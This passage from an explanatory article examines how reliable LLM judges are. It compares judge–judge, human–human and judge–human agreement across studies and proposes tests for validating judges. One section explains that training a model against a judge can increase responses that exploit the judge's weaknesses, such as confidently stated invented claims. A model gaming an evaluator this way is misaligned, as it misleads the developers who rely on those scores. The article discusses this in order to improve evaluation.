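| Llama chose its own summary, the panel chose GPT-3.5's | 43.8% |
| **All cases** | **80.2%** |

The overall figure would satisfy many developers, but the study was about the cases in the third row, where people agreed with the panel less than half the time. They sided with Llama on most of these cases, so a preference that the panel called biased may have been reasonable.

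This also changes the meaning of the study's main result. By adjusting Llama's internal activations, the researchers reversed up to 97% of the verdicts they had classed as biased. If the human check is right, more than half of those reversals changed a verdict that people agreed with to one they didn't.

The four percentages imply that the third row has only about 30 to 60 cases, so 43.8% can't be distinguished from chance. Some drop was also likely, because models tend to disagree about close pairs. A developer should expect the same problem whenever they use disagreement between models to choose cases, and should check the human labels for those cases separately.

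### Judges can share a standard that people don't

When human labels are expensive, developers may use several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the verdicts are right. But the judges could also agree because they all overlook the same things. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing the correlations between judges, between people, and between judges and people.

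Their clearest data come from 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored every answer. Only the first criterion in this table, task quality, had requirements that a rater could verify:

| Criterion | Judge–judge | Human–human | Judge–human | Estimated match between standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
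| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The last column isn't in the paper. It comes from a standard correction for noisy measurements:

match = judge–human correlation / √(judge–judge correlation × human–human correlation)

If LLM judges and people applied the same standard and differed only through independent errors, the correlation between their standards would be 1. For linguistic acceptability, it was only about 0.58, even though the judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other.

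Adding more judges helps less than adding people. The researchers measured how well judges' scores for linguistic acceptability matched the average of two people. The angles they report convert to correlations of 0.25 for one judge and, by extrapolation, about 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges. A third person reached 0.43, slightly more than the unlimited panel would. By the usual formula for averaging raters, a very large group of people would reach about 0.73.

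The gap doesn't prove that the judges are wrong. The researchers treat hallucinations as a subjective criterion, but whether an answer contains invented facts is at least partly a factual question, and people miss many such errors. Some of the mismatch on that criterion could come from errors that the judges detected and the people didn't.

Other comparisons lack the data to separate the two explanations. On 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues report a kappa of 0.445 between judges but 0.128 between judges and people. The dataset pools its annotators, so it provides no measure of agreement between people that would show how noisy the reference is. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges agreed on the better response in 87.7% of pairs, while comparative verdicts matched the human majority 73% of the time, but the two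 percentages come from different items.

The human reference is a particular problem in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, where the LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the three law students did, but correlated only weakly with the students' average. The students' low agreement with one another largely explains the weak correlation. Their alpha of 0.09 implies a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of the three. The judges' alpha was 0.41, so if they applied exactly the same standard as the students, a judge's expected correlation with that average would be roughly √(0.41 × 0.23), or 0.31. The observed correlations, from 0.16 to 0.33, are only a little lower on average, so they are weak evidence that the judges applied a different standard.

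The students also disagreed less than the alpha suggests. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but almost all were near the top of the five-point scale, which lowers alpha. The students and the judges ranked the study's three prompts in the same order. With 22 cases and such a narrow range of scores, the study can't establish whether the judges' standard differs from the students'.

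### Agreement may not carry over to new material

An agreement rate is measured on particular models, questions and languages, and may not hold for others. The 21 judges tested on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench ranked considerably differently on the two. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges' correlation with each other exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. Each language had between 60 and 300 items, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a developer can't assume that a judge validated in one language will work equally well in another.

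Stronger models create a different difficulty because they can answer questions that the judge can't, and Krumdick and colleagues found judges least reliable on those questions. Stronger models' errors may also be harder to notice, since obvious signs of a weak answer, such as repetition, become rarer.

The largest change comes when a developer uses the judge to train a model. Responses that trigger the judge's weaknesses appear in the gold set as often as they do among ordinary responses. Training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so it can make responses that exploit those weaknesses much more common.

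Suppose a judge picks the better response in 90% of ordinary pairs but in only 20% of pairs where the worse response contains a made-up claim stated confidently. If such pairs make up 4% of the gold set, the judge's agreement rate is about 87%. If training the model being judged raises their share to 50%, the rate falls to 55%, although the judge hasn't changed.

Early evidence suggests that training on human preferences has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, trained on such preferences by reinforcement learning, wrote more assertively than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons, so their accurate rankings don't show that a judge would rank such models accurately.

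A second judge can expose responses that exploit a quirk of the first, but not a weakness that both have.

### When preference is the right target

For some purposes, these objections don't matter. If a company wants to know which of two styles its customers like better, the customers' choices define the right answer. A judge that predicts 85% of those choices on new pairs is useful even if nobody knows why the customers made them.

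Some arenas claim only to measure preference. *Search Arena* (2025) treats the preferred response as the one closer to the user's personal preferences, not as the objectively correct one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, notes that the arena describes its ranking in similar terms.

Votes also carry some information about quality. On 100 comparisons from *Search Arena*, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random votes. Of 133 community votes checked for *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, 98 were rated clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable but debatable and 12 incorrect.

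Presentation can be part of quality, since a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow. *What Wins a Vote?* describes an earlier study in which adjusting for style changed an arena's ranking. That study couldn't determine whether style had biased the votes or was a sign of a better answer.

A single vote is an imperfect record of what a user wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If each person has a settled preference and votes for it with the same probability each time, that probability is about 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A judge that always picked the response each person settled on would then match only about 80% of single votes. The estimate is rough because people could also rate two responses as about the same.

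Users may also change their minds when they learn more. Someone who prefers confident tax advice today may not after the tax office rejects their return. If the developer wants lasting satisfaction, votes on first reading are only a proxy for it.

Average preferences don't show who is satisfied, either. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models in which two different populations produce identical pairwise results. In both, model f loses to every other model by 60% to 40%. In one population, 40% of users rank it first and the other 60% rank it last. In the other, every user ranks it fourth. A judge that reproduced the pairwise results perfectly wouldn't show a developer whether removing model f would upset anyone.

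### Tests that would support a wider claim

To show that a judge recognises quality as well as preference, a developer needs evidence beyond preference votes. Several tests would help:

- Test the judge on responses whose correctness is known, and report separately how it does on questions that it can and can't answer itself.
- Ask annotators to put correctness first. For *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer and considered length, fluency and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied.
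- Change one feature at a time. The developer can make a correct answer sound hesitant and a wrong one confident, then see whether the verdict changes. This needs no new labels, because the edits don't affect which answer is correct.
- Search for errors that the original annotators missed. In the study of summaries, having people review a model's suggestions raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131.
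- Collect extra human labels for the cases that will decide the result, such as those where judges disagree or where a judge prefers its own output.
- Label new samples whenever the models, language or type of question changes, and at intervals during training. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, describes a way to run a cheap judge on every prompt and calibrate it with trusted labels on a small share of them.
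- Where possible, compare verdicts with what happened when people used the responses, such as whether the code ran or the repair instructions worked.
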